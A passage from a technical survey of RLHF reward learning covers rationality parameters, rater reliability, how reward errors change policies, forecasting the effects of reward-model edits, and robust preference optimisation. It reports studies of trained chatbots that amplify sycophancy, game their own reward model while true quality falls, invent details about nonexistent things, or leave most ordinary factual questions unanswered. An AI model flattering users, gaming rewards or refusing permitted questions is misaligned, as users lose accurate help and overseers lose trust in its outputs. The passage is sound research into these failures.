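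β also affects which questions are worth asking. Ghosal and colleagues simulated a robot that chose whichever question it expected to be most informative. With the same β for every kind of feedback, demonstrations were the most informative when β was high, because they reveal a choice among many options. Comparisons were better when β was low. An erratic person with many options will often pick one that reveals little about what they want, whereas a comparison can leave out the uninformative options.

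In one test, the true β was 0.1 for demonstrations, 1 for stopping the robot and 10 for comparisons. A robot that assumed β = 1 for all three underrated the comparisons, and correcting β when choosing questions helped more than correcting it when interpreting the answers. In another test, the robot assumed β = 10 when the true values were 1 for demonstrations, 0.5 for comparisons and 0.1 for stopping. It still mostly asked for demonstrations, the most reliable source, but read too much into them, so correcting β when interpreting the answers helped more. Assuming a low β is therefore not always safe, because it can lead a robot to neglect its best source of information.

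Ghosal and colleagues then tested seven people on a similar grid. The experimenters told them what each colour was worth, using five different sets of values, and collected five demonstrations and five comparisons for each set. They made the demonstrations difficult on purpose, with slippery controls and six moves per second, but let people take as long as they liked over comparisons. For each set of values, the robot used a β fitted to the same person's feedback on the other four sets, giving 35 trials.

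The fitted β beat the default of 1 for demonstrations (p = 0.02), and the evidence was strongest when the robot chose between demonstrations and comparisons (p = 0.0001). For comparisons alone, which people answered almost perfectly, there was no clear difference (p = 0.34). These p-values are probably too small, because the test treated the 35 trials as independent although each person contributed five. The method also depends on telling people what to want, so the fitted β applies to their own preferences only if they are equally reliable when pursuing those.

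### Raters of unequal reliability

Suppose one group of raters compares answers X and Z, and prefers X 70% of the time. A second group compares Y and Z, and prefers Y 60% of the time. If β₁ and β₂ are the two groups' rationality parameters, the votes imply:

r(X) − r(Z) = ln(0.7/0.3)/β₁ = 0.847/β₁

r(Y) − r(Z) = ln(0.6/0.4)/β₂ = 0.405/β₂

If the groups are equally reliable, X ranks above Y. If group 1 is more than 0.847/0.405 = 2.09 times as reliable as group 2, Y ranks above X, because group 2's weaker majority reflects careless voting more than a small difference in quality. Xing's participants differed by up to a factor of six when judging angles, so a ratio of 2.09 between two individuals would not be surprising. Large groups would usually differ less, but a group of experts and a group of hurried casual workers might differ this much.

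Every ratio fits the two votes perfectly, so more votes of the same kind can't settle the ranking. Repeating the questions doesn't help either, because in this model a group that splits 60–40 will repeat its answers 52% of the time, whether the split comes from a low β or a small gap. The analyst needs outside evidence, such as questions with known answers or a pair that both groups have judged.

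Suppose group 2 also compares X with Z and prefers X only 57% of the time. The log-odds of that vote are 0.282, a third of group 1's 0.847, which suggests that group 1 is three times as reliable. Y then ranks first. But this ranking assumes that both groups want the same things. If group 2 simply likes X less, the estimated ratio is wrong, and no single ranking represents both groups. Liu and colleagues argue that the analyst must first decide whether to estimate an average preference, separate preferences for each group, or something else.

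Differences in β within a group of raters can also matter, even if everyone wants the same things and answers the same questions. Suppose half the raters have β = 0.5 and half have β = 2. With a reward gap of 1, 75% of votes go to the better answer, and with a gap of 4, 94% do. An analyst who assumes a single β will conclude that the second gap is about 2.5 times the first, when it is four times as large. The analyst will rank the answers correctly, but a decision that depends on the size of the gaps, such as whether to risk a bad answer, could be wrong.

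In *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) estimate a separate β for each worker together with the rewards. They can do this when many workers judge items from a shared pool, because workers who often contradict the overall pattern get a lower β. The analyst can learn only how the workers' values of β compare with one another. The analyst also has to assume that workers are, on the whole, trying to answer correctly, because reversing the sign of every reward and every β leaves the predictions unchanged.

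Shejole and colleagues tested their method on two datasets with known answers. In one, 4,091 workers had judged which of two faces was older, and separate values of β raised accuracy from Bradley-Terry's 79.01% to 79.21%. In the other, 624 workers had judged which of two passages was harder to read, and accuracy rose from 68.04% to 69.59%. The gain on faces may be small partly because the dataset's creators had already removed workers who failed easy checks.

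Giving each worker a separate β helped more when Shejole and colleagues added simulated spammers to the faces dataset. Some spammers answered at random, some always chose the same side, and some deliberately gave wrong answers. As spammers rose to 44% of all workers, methods with worker-specific β stayed the most accurate, while Bradley-Terry became much less accurate. But these tests had objectively correct answers. When raters compare chatbot responses, a method of this kind could mistake a rater with unusual but firm preferences for a careless one.

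Numerical ratings raise a related problem. *PEBS* (2026) points out that annotators use a 0-to-100 scale differently, so pooling their scores can make these habits look like differences in reward. The method corrects each annotator's scale, but pulls the correction towards the group average for annotators with little data.

Even a separate β for each rater may be too simple. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that demographic and psychological traits did little to predict which annotators would be inconsistent in PRISM and PluriHarms. In PluriHarms, inconsistency varied more between themes than between annotators, so a rater who is reliable on privacy might be erratic on self-harm. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) lets β depend on contextual information and calculates confidence bounds for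 the learned reward. These bounds account for limited data, but not for the possibility that the assumed relationship between context and β is wrong.

### When reward scale changes the policy

In RLHF, β can matter even with unlimited votes from equally reliable raters, because it sets the scale of the learned reward gaps. If the developer keeps the KL coefficient λ fixed, larger gaps move the trained policy further from its starting point.

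Suppose the starting policy gives A and B equally often, and 75% of raters prefer A. The ideal trained policy gives A with odds of 3^(1/(βλ)) to 1, where β is the rationality parameter the analyst assumes. With λ = 1, the policy gives A 75% of the time if β = 1, 90% if β = 0.5, and 63% if β = 2.

A low β is riskier here, because it inflates the reward gaps and moves the policy further. This reverses the usual advice about which error is safer. For Ghosal and colleagues' robot, a high β led to overconfidence. If the analyst adjusts λ to keep β × λ constant, the policy is the same for every β.

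### Setting β for each comparison

In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues propose giving each comparison its own β. An AI detector estimates the probability D that a cognitive bias influenced the recorded choice, and the method then sets:

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

The threshold θ is the value of D at which β falls to one half, and k controls how sharply it falls. In the larger experiment, θ was 0.40 and k was 30, so β fell abruptly, from 0.95 for a comparison with D = 0.30 to 0.05 for one with D = 0.50.

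Horter and colleagues used two sets of questions designed to trigger biases. BRU has 205 questions covering eight biases, such as the gambler's fallacy. CogBias has about 29,000 usable questions covering 29 biases. Each training pair consisted of a correct or least biased answer and a biased one. The researchers simulated human raters by labelling the biased answer as preferred in a chosen share of cases.

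They then trained reward models and chatbots on these labels. The table shows how often the CogBias chatbots gave the correct or least biased answer. Before this training, the underlying model did so 42.4% of the time.

| Biased to correct labels | Fixed β = 1 | β set by the detector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 to 1 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 to 1 | 1.8% | 53.5% |
| Varied at random between questions | 49.3% | 83.7% |

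At 3 to 1, Horter and colleagues also tried fixing β at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and using a random β for each question. All of these did about as badly as β = 1. On BRU, the detector raised the score from about 10% to 49.2%, though with only 21 test questions.

No fixed β could have worked, because when three-quarters of the labels favour the biased answer, every positive β implies that this answer is better. Lowering β from 1 to 0.1 only makes its apparent lead ten times larger.

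The result reverses only if β differs between correct and biased labels on the same question. When the reward gap is near zero, each label pushes it in favour of its own answer with a strength proportional to the label's β. With three biased labels for every correct one, the correct answer gets the higher reward if its label's β is more than three times that of a biased label. With the CogBias settings, values of D only 0.08 apart are enough to reverse the result if they are equally far from the threshold, on opposite sides.

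An ablation supports this explanation. The researchers stopped using the rater's chosen answer to set β, and set it only according to whether the question was likely to trigger a bias. This gave both kinds of label the same β, and the resulting chatbot scored 9.4% on BRU, compared with 9.9% for a fixed β of 1.

The method therefore relies heavily on the detector, which is itself an assumption about human judgement. On CogBias, the detector distinguished the biased answer from the better one 82.2% of the time, after 20 labelled examples of each bias were used to reverse its scores for biases it consistently got backwards. For biases where the detector was more than 85% accurate, the chatbot's score rose by over 80 percentage points compared with a fixed β. For the four biases where it was less than 55% accurate, the score rose by at most one point.

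Horter and colleagues also added random noise to the detector's scores until its accuracy fell to 57%. On average, the difference in β was still larger when the detector was right than when it was wrong. However, they measured only the values of β and didn't train new chatbots on them. The noise was also random, whereas a real detector could make systematic mistakes, such as treating every confident answer as unbiased.

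The analyst should repeat the training with different detectors and thresholds, and with and without the correction for reversed scores. Ordinary preference data have no answer key for measuring a detector's accuracy, so if two plausible detectors disagree about which comparisons are biased, the analyst should include both in the plausible set.

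## How much does the trained policy change?

Two models of human judgement can produce very different rewards but almost the same policy, or similar rewards but very different policies. People use the policy, so an analyst who has refitted the reward under several models still has to check whether the chatbot or robot would behave differently. Measuring the distance between the rewards isn't enough, because a reward's effect also depends on the starting policy and on how strongly training pushes towards high scores.

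### When a large change in reward has little effect

RLHF trains a chatbot on its own responses, so a response that it almost never writes has little influence, whatever its reward. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss et al., 2026) proves this for a simplified policy that answers a single prompt. If two rewards differ only on a set of rare responses, the trained policies stay close together, but the guarantee weakens quickly with more training. With the other quantities in the paper's formula set to 1, it guarantees that the policies stay within one percentage point only if the rare responses start with a total probability below about one in a million. Doubling the training time lowers that limit to about four in 100 billion.

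Errors about bad responses also tend to matter little. A response that scores below the chatbot's starting average usually becomes rarer during training, whether its reward is low or very low. In the earlier example with answers A, B and C, assuming 10% flips makes C look much worse, but this changes little for a chatbot that already avoids C.

The benchmark paper *RewardBench 2* (2025) includes a group of eight reward models whose benchmark scores ranged from 55.5 to 68.5. The policies trained with them all scored between 59.5 and 60.7, and the reward model with the lowest score produced the best policy. These scores are averages, so the eight policies may still behave differently in ways the tests didn't measure.

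Shang and colleagues also prove that a wrong reward can speed up learning. If a mediocre response is common at the start, training can get stuck on it for a long time, and a reward that scores it too low prevents this. A good policy is therefore weak evidence that the model of human judgement used to train it was right.

### When a small change in reward has a large effect

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) warns that training can magnify reward errors that look minor. Suppose two responses start equally likely and one has a reward 0.05 higher. With a KL coefficient λ of 1, the ideal trained policy gives the better response 51% of the time. With λ = 0.005, it gives that response about 22,000 times as often as the other. If a different model of human judgement lowers the gap by 0.1, the policy favours the other response just as strongly.

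Without any penalty, even the smallest change can make the policy jump from one option to another when the two are nearly tied. Xu (2025) proves in *The Policy Cliff* that a bonus for varied choices removes such jumps but makes the policy more random. The KL penalty has a similar smoothing effect in the two-response example. With λ = 0.005, if a response's lead of 0.001 becomes a deficit of 0.001, the probability of choosing it only falls from 55% to 45%.

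*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) compares two reward models, one built on Qwen and one on Llama, both families of open language models. Each predicted 79.8% of held-out preferences correctly, but the small chatbots trained on them behaved very differently. When asked about some 300 studies, laws, companies and other things that don't exist, chatbots trained on the Qwen-based reward model invented details in 97–100% of cases, compared with 17–30% for those trained on the Llama-based one. However, the second group also left 67–98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, usually explaining how to look up the answer, while the first group left 10% unanswered.

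Both reward models assumed Bradley-Terry and learned from the same pool of comparisons, which stronger reward models had labelled, so most of the difference probably comes from the underlying networks rather than the human judgement models. A comparison of human judgement models should therefore keep the network fixed.

### Scoring every policy under every reward

The direct test is to train one policy per human judgement model, then score every policy under every reward. The table shows these scores for the earlier votes, in which 70% of people prefer A to B and 88% prefer B to C. A score of 0% means the policy does no better than the starting policy, which gives each answer equally often, and 100% means it always gives the best answer under that reward.

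| Policy trained under | Chance of A | Score: Bradley-Terry reward | Score: 10% flips reward | Score: length bonus reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 84% | 89% | 91% | 81% |
| 10% of labels flipped | 84% | 89% | 91% | 82% |
| Length bonus of 1.00 | 17% | 43% | 53% | 96% |

With λ set to 0.50, 0.67 and 0.095 respectively, all three policies have the same KL divergence from the starting policy. Each is the best policy at that divergence under its own reward, so the other scores in a column show how much worse a policy does when it is trained on a wrong assumption. If λ had been 0.50 for all three, the third policy would have given B 57% of the time instead of 83%, and part of the difference between policies would have come from the scale of the rewards.

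The first two policies are almost identical, so whether raters flip 10% of their labels hardly matters here. The length bonus does matter. Correcting for a length bias that raters don't have lowers the score from 89% to 43%, a larger drop than from ignoring one they do have (96% to 81%).

Real training doesn't always find the best policy for its reward. Jiang, Kulic and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility*, trained simulated robots to drive on a motorway and to receive objects from people, using several models of how people move. They then tested the driving policies with human models fitted to separate recordings. Training with the same human model used in the test sometimes gave worse results than training with a different one. So if policy A scores higher than policy B on B's own reward, A may simply have trained more successfully.

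Chance also affects the results in the table. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models per task that differed only in their random seeds and were almost equally accurate. They let each model pick the best of several responses and had the others score its choice. Models with a different seed in pretraining, the first stage of training on general text, scored the choices significantly lower than the model that made them. Given 16 summaries or chatbot replies, two such models picked different ones as the best more than half the time.

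*Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that scores for trained policies also depend on the training algorithm, so the analyst should use the same algorithm for every policy. Each policy should be trained from scratch, because McKinney, Krueger and colleagues found in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) that a learned reward can work for the policy trained alongside it but fail to train a new one.

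The analyst should also score each policy at several points during training. In one run in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), the chatbot's rating from its own reward model rose from 1,808 to 1,972 between steps 320 and 460, while its rating on a separate reference scale fell from 803 to 502.

Knox and colleagues ran a small version of the direct test with real human preferences between clips of a van. They inferred the reward twice from the same preferences, once assuming that people judge by partial return and once assuming that they judge by regret. The regret model tended to lead to better policies under the known true reward.

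For chatbots, the main obstacle is the compute needed for training. Five human judgement models with three seeds each require 15 training runs, and a run can take hundreds of GPU-hours. Scoring the finished policies takes much less compute.

### Forecasting the change from a sample of responses

Wang and colleagues' paper on forecasting the effects of reward-model edits describes a method that takes less compute. It predicts how a countable feature of the responses, such as the number of list items, will change when a new reward model replaces the old one.

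Write f(y) for the amount of the feature in response y, π(y) for the current policy's probability of giving y, and Δr(y) for the new reward minus the old one. If the current policy is the ideal one for the old reward, the derivation takes three steps:

1. The ideal policy weights each response by exp(reward/λ), so adding Δr to the reward multiplies π(y) by exp(Δr(y)/λ). We then rescale all the probabilities to add up to 1.
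2. When Δr is small compared with λ, exp(Δr/λ) is close to 1 + Δr/λ. After rescaling, the new probability is about π(y) × [1 + (Δr(y) − average Δr)/λ]. Responses whose reward rose by more than average become more likely, and the rest become less likely.
3. Multiplying by f(y) and adding up over all responses gives the new average of the feature. It differs from the old average by about Cov(f, Δr)/λ.

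Cov(f, Δr) is the covariance: for each response, we multiply the feature's difference from its average by Δr's difference from its average, then average these products. We do this separately for each prompt because training moves probability between responses to the same prompt. A rare response seldom appears in the sample, so a large change in its reward usually has little effect on the forecast.

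Real training may stop well before it reaches the ideal policy. Early in training, the change is still proportional to the covariance, but the multiplier is roughly the learning rate times the number of steps instead of 1/λ. The covariance therefore predicts the direction of the change. To predict its size, researchers also need the multiplier, which they can estimate from past runs.

Suppose a chatbot gives four responses to one prompt, all equally likely:

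| Response | List items | Old reward | New reward | Δr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | +0.3 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | +0.2 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.9 | 0.6 | −0.3 |

The average number of list items is 3 and the average Δr is 0, so the covariance is:

[(−3 × 0.3) + (−1 × 0.2) + (1 × −0.2) + (3 × −0.3)] / 4 = −0.55

With λ = 1, the forecast is that the average will fall by 0.55, from 3 to 2.45, which is close to the 2.46 under the exact ideal policy. With λ = 0.1, the forecast is a fall of 5.5, which is impossible because the average was only 3. The exact fall is 2.4, so the forecast gets only the direction right.

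When the change is large, even its predicted direction can be wrong. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove an exact version of the formula for training from a starting policy, with exp(reward/λ) in place of the reward. They point out that a few responses with very high rewards can then outweigh all the others. For example, suppose half of a chatbot's responses correct a user's mistake and have a reward of 0.1. The other half agree with the mistake, and of these, 99 in 100 have a reward of 0 and one in 100 has a reward of 5. Corrections have the higher average reward, so training with λ = 10 makes agreement very slightly rarer. With λ = 1, however, agreement rises from 50% to 69%.

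### How well the forecast worked

Wang and colleagues started from six versions of a chatbot with 1.7 billion parameters, each already trained for 600 steps. They made eight edited reward models that gave more or less reward for four features: headers and bold text, list markers, closing summaries, and lists of resources. To make each edit, they added pairs of responses that were identical except for one feature and shifted the labels on those pairs. A ninth reward model, the placebo, was trained on the same pairs with unshifted labels. Training all six chatbots on all nine reward models for 200 steps took 54 runs and about 770 GPU-hours. They finalized every forecast before the runs, using 16 responses to each of 200 prompts.

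Under two of the edited reward models, many responses hit the length limit, so the researchers excluded both models under a rule they had set in advance. That left six reward models and 24 forecasts, one for each combination of reward model and feature. Twenty of these forecasts had the same direction for all six chatbots, and all 20 directions were correct.

The covariance method also explained 82% of the change in headers, list markers and length, measured in standard deviations. The alternative method, which explained 50%, measured the average drop in score when the researchers deleted each feature from a response, and forecast from the changes in that drop. It did about as well as the covariance method on formatting but explained only 7% of the change in length, compared with 84%. When headers added more to the score, longer responses that contained them also gained reward, and deleting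 the headers alone doesn't capture that.

The multipliers behind these percentages were fitted to the same runs, so the percentages are better evidence about the pattern of changes than about their absolute size. The fitted multipliers were between 41 and 49, while the ideal formula gives 1/λ = 200, so the policies moved less than a quarter as far as the formula implies. For a harder test, Wang and colleagues kept those multipliers and replaced the original reward model with three trained on more comparisons. The covariance method predicted all seven directions on which the forecasts agreed and explained 66% of the change, but one replacement led to about three times as many extra headers as predicted.

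Forecasts of quality did not hold for as long. Wang and colleagues used the same covariance to forecast changes in the gap between a response's score from the original reward model and its quality, as judged by two stronger reward models. Over steps 20–30, the predicted and actual effects of the six edits on this gap had a rank correlation of 0.94. By steps 160–200, the correlation was −0.77, so the edits predicted to narrow the gap most tended to widen it most. The three replacement reward models kept their predicted order.

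A short training run would also have been misleading, because the observed ranking at step 25 had reversed by step 200. The reversal seems related to how far the policies moved, and they moved furthest after edits that reduced the reward for headers. In a later experiment, the researchers recalculated the covariance after 400 training steps with a reward model that rewarded formatting less. The incentive to remove formatting had doubled with λ = 0.02 and reversed with λ = 0.005. The researchers recommend repeating the calculation during training.

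### Applying the forecast to human judgement models

Wang and colleagues tested edits to reward models. They didn't refit rewards to the same votes under different models of human judgement, so applying their forecast to that case is an untested inference.

There are good reasons to expect it to predict at least the direction of change. The derivation uses only a sample of responses and two sets of scores, so it doesn't matter why the scores differ. Shapira and colleagues also prove that if the Bradley-Terry model fits the votes and raters favour agreement with users' mistakes, on average in log-odds, then the reward favours it too, and mild training makes the chatbot agree with those mistakes more often.

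They also found that, on about 30–40% of prompts containing a user's mistake, public reward models scored agreeing responses higher on average than corrections. Choosing the highest-scoring of many responses increased agreement on those prompts and reduced it on the others.

The size of a change is harder to predict. Some models of human judgement change the reward a lot, and the approximation is least reliable for large changes. The tests also used small chatbots and features that simple rules can count. Deception and subtle factual errors are much harder to measure.

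A proper test would fit several human judgement models to the same votes, using the same network and seeds, and record the forecasts before training a policy under each model. Until someone does this, the forecasts are most useful for deciding which policies to train first. The analyst can score one sample of responses with every refitted reward model and calculate the covariances for behaviours such as refusing requests or agreeing with users' mistakes. The first full training runs should use the human judgement models whose forecasts differ most. The analyst should also train policies under a few models with similar forecasts, as a check.

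## Can training be made robust to uncertainty about the human model?

Training a separate policy under each human judgement model shows where the policies differ, but a developer usually releases only one. The developer could try to train a single policy that does reasonably well under every plausible model. Researchers have tried leaving part of the human judgement model unspecified, training for the worst case within some distance of the data, and combining several reward models. These methods can help against random errors but, in the forms tested so far, do little about a bias that all raters share.

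### Leaving the link function open

A developer who doesn't know the link function can let the data determine it. Kallus does this by extending direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular alternative to RLHF that trains the policy on people's comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO turns around the earlier formula for the ideal trained policy to give the reward gap in terms of the policy:

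t(A, B) = ln(π(A)/π₀(A)) − ln(π(B)/π₀(B))

r(A) − r(B) = λ × t(A, B)

Here π₀ is the starting policy and π is the trained one. If the starting policy gives A and B equally often and the ideal policy gives A 75% of the time, then t is ln 3, or 1.10. DPO uses λ × t as the reward gap in the Bradley-Terry formula and adjusts the policy until the formula fits the votes.

Kallus replaces the logistic curve with an unknown one:

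P(A preferred to B) = F(t(A, B))

F can be any curve that never falls as t rises. Economists call this a single-index model, because the prompt and the two answers affect the vote only through one number, t. The formula no longer contains λ, since changing λ has the same effect as stretching F sideways. For the same reason, the developer doesn't have to assume a value of β, and instead chooses how far the final policy may move from the starting one, measured by KL divergence, and rescales t to match.

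A developer can learn the shape of F from comparisons among three or more answers. In the earlier example, 94% of raters preferred a brilliant answer to a cautious one, and 75% preferred the cautious answer to a bad one. The bold style was worth the risk only if the first reward gap was more than twice the second. Suppose that, among three other answers, 75% of raters prefer X to Y and 75% prefer Y to Z. The gap between X and Z is then exactly twice the gap that produces a 75% preference. The chatbot should be bold if fewer than 94% prefer X to Z, and cautious if more than 94% do. Kallus proves that sufficiently varied comparisons of this kind determine the ideal policy if the network can represent it.

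Kallus offers several ways to fit the model. One finds the best non-decreasing curve for each candidate policy, and another estimates the curve by averaging votes from pairs with similar values of t. A ranking method doesn't estimate the curve, and instead checks whether pairs with a larger t also have more votes for the first answer.

In simulations with 1,000 comparisons, all of these methods and DPO did well when the true curve was logistic. Kallus then used a curve that stayed close to 50% until the reward gap was fairly large. DPO did worse as the curve moved further from logistic, while the averaging method earned the most reward throughout. The best-curve method was less accurate, but the change barely affected it. The ranking method lost some of its robustness because its practical version uses a logistic loss. A small test on a chatbot with 0.6 billion parameters showed a similar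 pattern, although the averaging and best-curve methods were less stable. A reward model supplied the preferences, and Kallus advises reading the results only qualitatively.

The averaging method also fits the votes equally well if every reward changes sign, the reversal Armstrong and Mindermann described. Kallus chooses the sign that makes t positively correlated with the votes. This works only because the method assumes that people tend to vote for what they want.

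### Using only the direction of the vote

*Sign-SZPO* uses even less information about the curve. At each step, the algorithm makes a small random change to the policy, samples behaviour from the old and new versions, and collects votes on which is better. If most votes favour the new version, the policy moves in the direction of the change, and otherwise in the opposite direction. The curve has to be increasing and symmetric, so that equal rewards give a 50–50 vote, but its exact shape doesn't matter.

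The paper compares this algorithm with ZPG, a similar method that uses the logistic curve to turn votes into estimated reward gaps. Each method trained two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper, and the table shows the average true reward of the final policies.

| Robot | Method | Logistic votes | Straight-line votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | ZPG | 1,734 | 1,346 |
| HalfCheetah | Sign-SZPO | 1,589 | 1,542 |
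| Hopper | ZPG | 3,079 | 2,831 |
| Hopper | Sign-SZPO | 3,055 | 3,006 |

ZPG did slightly better than Sign-SZPO when ZPG's assumption was right, and worse when it was wrong. Ordinary RLHF scored far below both methods even with logistic votes, so the choice of algorithm mattered more here than the link function.

Ignoring the size of the reward gaps can also lead to the wrong policy. In the cautious-or-bold example, the bold style wins 94% of votes when its answer is brilliant, which happens a third of the time, and 25% when it is bad. Its average share is (94% + 2 × 25%)/3 = 48%, so the cautious style wins the majority of votes. But if the true curve is logistic, the bold style earns more reward on average. *Sign-SZPO* addresses this by having people compare the average quality of large batches of behaviour, but acknowledges that people may not be able to do this accurately.

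### Why an open curve doesn't remove a bias

An unknown curve covers many kinds of random error, including uniform label flips and a wrong β. It doesn't cover a bias towards a particular kind of answer. Suppose raters add a bonus b to long answers:

P(A preferred to B) = F([r(A) + b(A)] − [r(B) + b(B)])

This is still a single-index model, but its index is r + b instead of r. A method that learns F perfectly will still learn to value length, as Bradley-Terry training does.

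Kallus's method also assumes that the noise is the same for every comparison. That assumption fails if raters are reliable on easy questions but miss subtle errors in fluent answers. Kallus also considers a weaker assumption, that the noise can vary as long as the better answer always gets more than half the votes. The data then show which of two answers is better but generally not by how much, so two rewards can fit equally well and lead to different policies. Even this weaker assumption fails if raters are biased enough to make the worse answer win.

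### Training for the worst case near the data

Distributionally robust optimisation is meant to handle data that differ from the sample. The developer defines a set of possible datasets or vote shares around the observed ones, then trains the policy that does best in the worst case within that set. A radius, ρ, determines the size of the set.

Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, apply this to the votes alone and call their method DPO-PRO. Let q be the observed share of raters who prefer A to B. Let ℓ(A) be the policy's loss if the label says that A is better, and ℓ(B) its loss if the label says that B is better. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that DPO's formula gives to that label. Training chooses the policy that minimises:

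average over pairs of: max over p of [p × ℓ(A) + (1 − p) × ℓ(B)]

where (p − q)² ≤ ρ × q(1 − q)

The worst case is p = q − √(ρq(1 − q)) if the policy leans towards A, and p = q + √(ρq(1 − q)) if it leans towards B. Values below 0 are set to 0, and values above 1 are set to 1. Calculating p adds almost no computation to training.

If 70% of raters prefer A and ρ is 0.1, the true share could be anywhere from 55.5% to 84.5%. A policy that leans towards A does best by acting as if only 55.5% of raters preferred A, which reduces the implied reward gap from 0.85 to 0.22. At this radius, any vote share for A between about 35% and 65% counts as a tie, so the comparison creates no incentive for the policy to change how often it gives each answer.

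DPO-PRO therefore makes the policy less confident, especially where raters are divided. It can reduce the majority's preference to zero but cannot reverse it, so if a bias has led most raters to prefer the worse answer, the method can at best ignore their preference.

### What the radius means

The developer chooses ρ, and no single value corresponds to a particular human judgement model. The table shows the smallest ρ that would include the corrected vote share under several assumptions. The first three rows use the earlier votes on A, B and C. In the last row, 98% of raters choose a flattering answer that only 40% would choose without the bias.

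| Assumption | Observed vote | Corrected vote | Radius needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of labels flipped, A against B | 70% | 75% | 0.012 |
| 10% of labels flipped, B against C | 88% | 97.5% | 0.085 |
| Length bonus of 1.00, A against B | 70% | 46% | 0.27 |
| Strong shared liking for flattery | 98% | 40% | 17 |

The same flip rate needs a radius seven times as large for one pair as for the other. The last row is more worrying, because near-unanimous votes get the narrowest range even when a bias caused the agreement. With a radius of 17, even a 98% majority would count as a tie, so the policy would learn almost nothing from any vote.

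The range disappears when q is 0 or 1, which happens when every rater agrees or when a dataset has only one label per pair, as preference datasets typically do. Kim and colleagues point out that DPO-PRO is then identical to DPO. They suggest moving q slightly away from 0 or 1, but the developer then also has to choose how far to move it.

A set of this kind also doesn't capture how errors on different pairs are related. A length bias pushes votes towards the longer answer in every pair. But DPO-PRO considers the worst case for each pair separately, so its worst case may have raters overrating length in one comparison and underrating it in the next. The set can therefore include many unrealistic patterns of error while excluding a realistic one.

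### Gains and costs in experiments

Kim and colleagues tested DPO-PRO on a small chatbot, using preference labels from a reward model. They flipped the labels at different rates and measured how often the same reward model scored the chatbot's answer above the dataset's preferred answer.

| Labels flipped | DPO | DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.8% | 32.6% | 27.2% |
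| 30% | 28.2% | 27.8% | 27.0% |
| 60% | 21.8% | 22.0% | 24.1% |

The larger radius lowered performance by 2.6 percentage points without noise and raised it by 2.3 with 60% of labels flipped. At that flip rate most labels are wrong, so a method that learns less from them should do less harm. With 30% flipped, which is closer to published estimates of label noise, DPO did slightly better than DPO-PRO at every radius tested. When an AI judge compared the answers instead, DPO also did slightly better without noise.

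In a second experiment, a language model designed reward functions for deciding which mothers should receive calls from a health programme. Without noise, DPO won 55.0% of comparisons and DPO-PRO won 35.3%. With 30% of the labels flipped, DPO fell to 45.0% but DPO-PRO rose to 63.9%. Robustness could explain a smaller fall, but not such a large improvement with worse labels, so chance may have played a large part.

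Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, use a set around the whole dataset, mainly to prepare for a different mix of prompts. The set's radius is a total variation distance, which is the share of the data's weight that can move. With a radius of ρ = 0.2, the worst case can move 20% of the weight from comparisons the reward model predicts well to ones it predicts badly.

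Mandal and colleagues tested the reward models on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model prefers the better of two answers. The average score was 72.3 with standard training and 72.9 with robust training at a radius of ρ = 0.2, a difference about as large as the standard errors. The reasoning score rose from 66.8 to 71.4, but the score on difficult chat questions fell from 45.0 to 42.5. Larger radii did much worse, averaging 61.0 at ρ = 0.4 and 46.4 at ρ = 1.0. But when they applied the same idea to DPO, the best radius was 0.4 on one outside test and 0.8 on another. A radius that works for one training method may therefore be a poor choice for another.

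*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) addresses cases where people's preferences differ from those in the training data. In one experiment, the researchers trained small models on simulated preferences that mostly favoured text expressing fear, then tested them on preferences that gradually shifted towards anger. DPO did best when the test matched the training data but became much worse as the preferences shifted, while the robust versions remained fairly stable.

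Xu and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter chatbot and tested its general abilities. One robust version raised its instruction-following score from 0.62 to 0.75 and its mathematics score from 0.03 to 0.22, but lowered its multi-step reasoning score from 0.44 to 0.36. In theory, robust training may also need more data. Their guarantee requires 16 times as many comparisons to halve the error, while ordinary DPO requires four times as many. They don't know whether a better proof could remove this difference.

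Mandal and colleagues' algorithm and one of Xu and colleagues' two algorithms only reweight comparisons that people have already made. This can help if a few careful raters preferred short, correct answers and the reward model predicts their votes badly. But if every rater favoured the longer answer, every reweighting will favour it too. Mislabelled comparisons are also hard to predict, so reweighting may give them more influence. Xu and colleagues' other algorithm allows for small changes to the comparisons themselves, in practice by penalising a policy whose loss is very sensitive to such changes. This penalty does not represent any particular human bias.

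Developers usually set the radius by trying several values. They may choose the one that best predicts held-out votes, but those votes will contain the same biases as the training data. A better approach would be to start from the set of plausible human judgement models, work out which vote shares each one implies, and train against those.

### Worst cases among possible rewards

*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* looks for the worst case among rewards instead of datasets. It starts with every reward that fits the available feedback, called the feasible set, and chooses the answer whose largest possible error is smallest:

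choose x to minimise: max over feasible rewards r of loss(r, x)

This is a minimax rule, one of several ways to decide under uncertainty. The feedback determines the size of the set, so there is no radius to choose.

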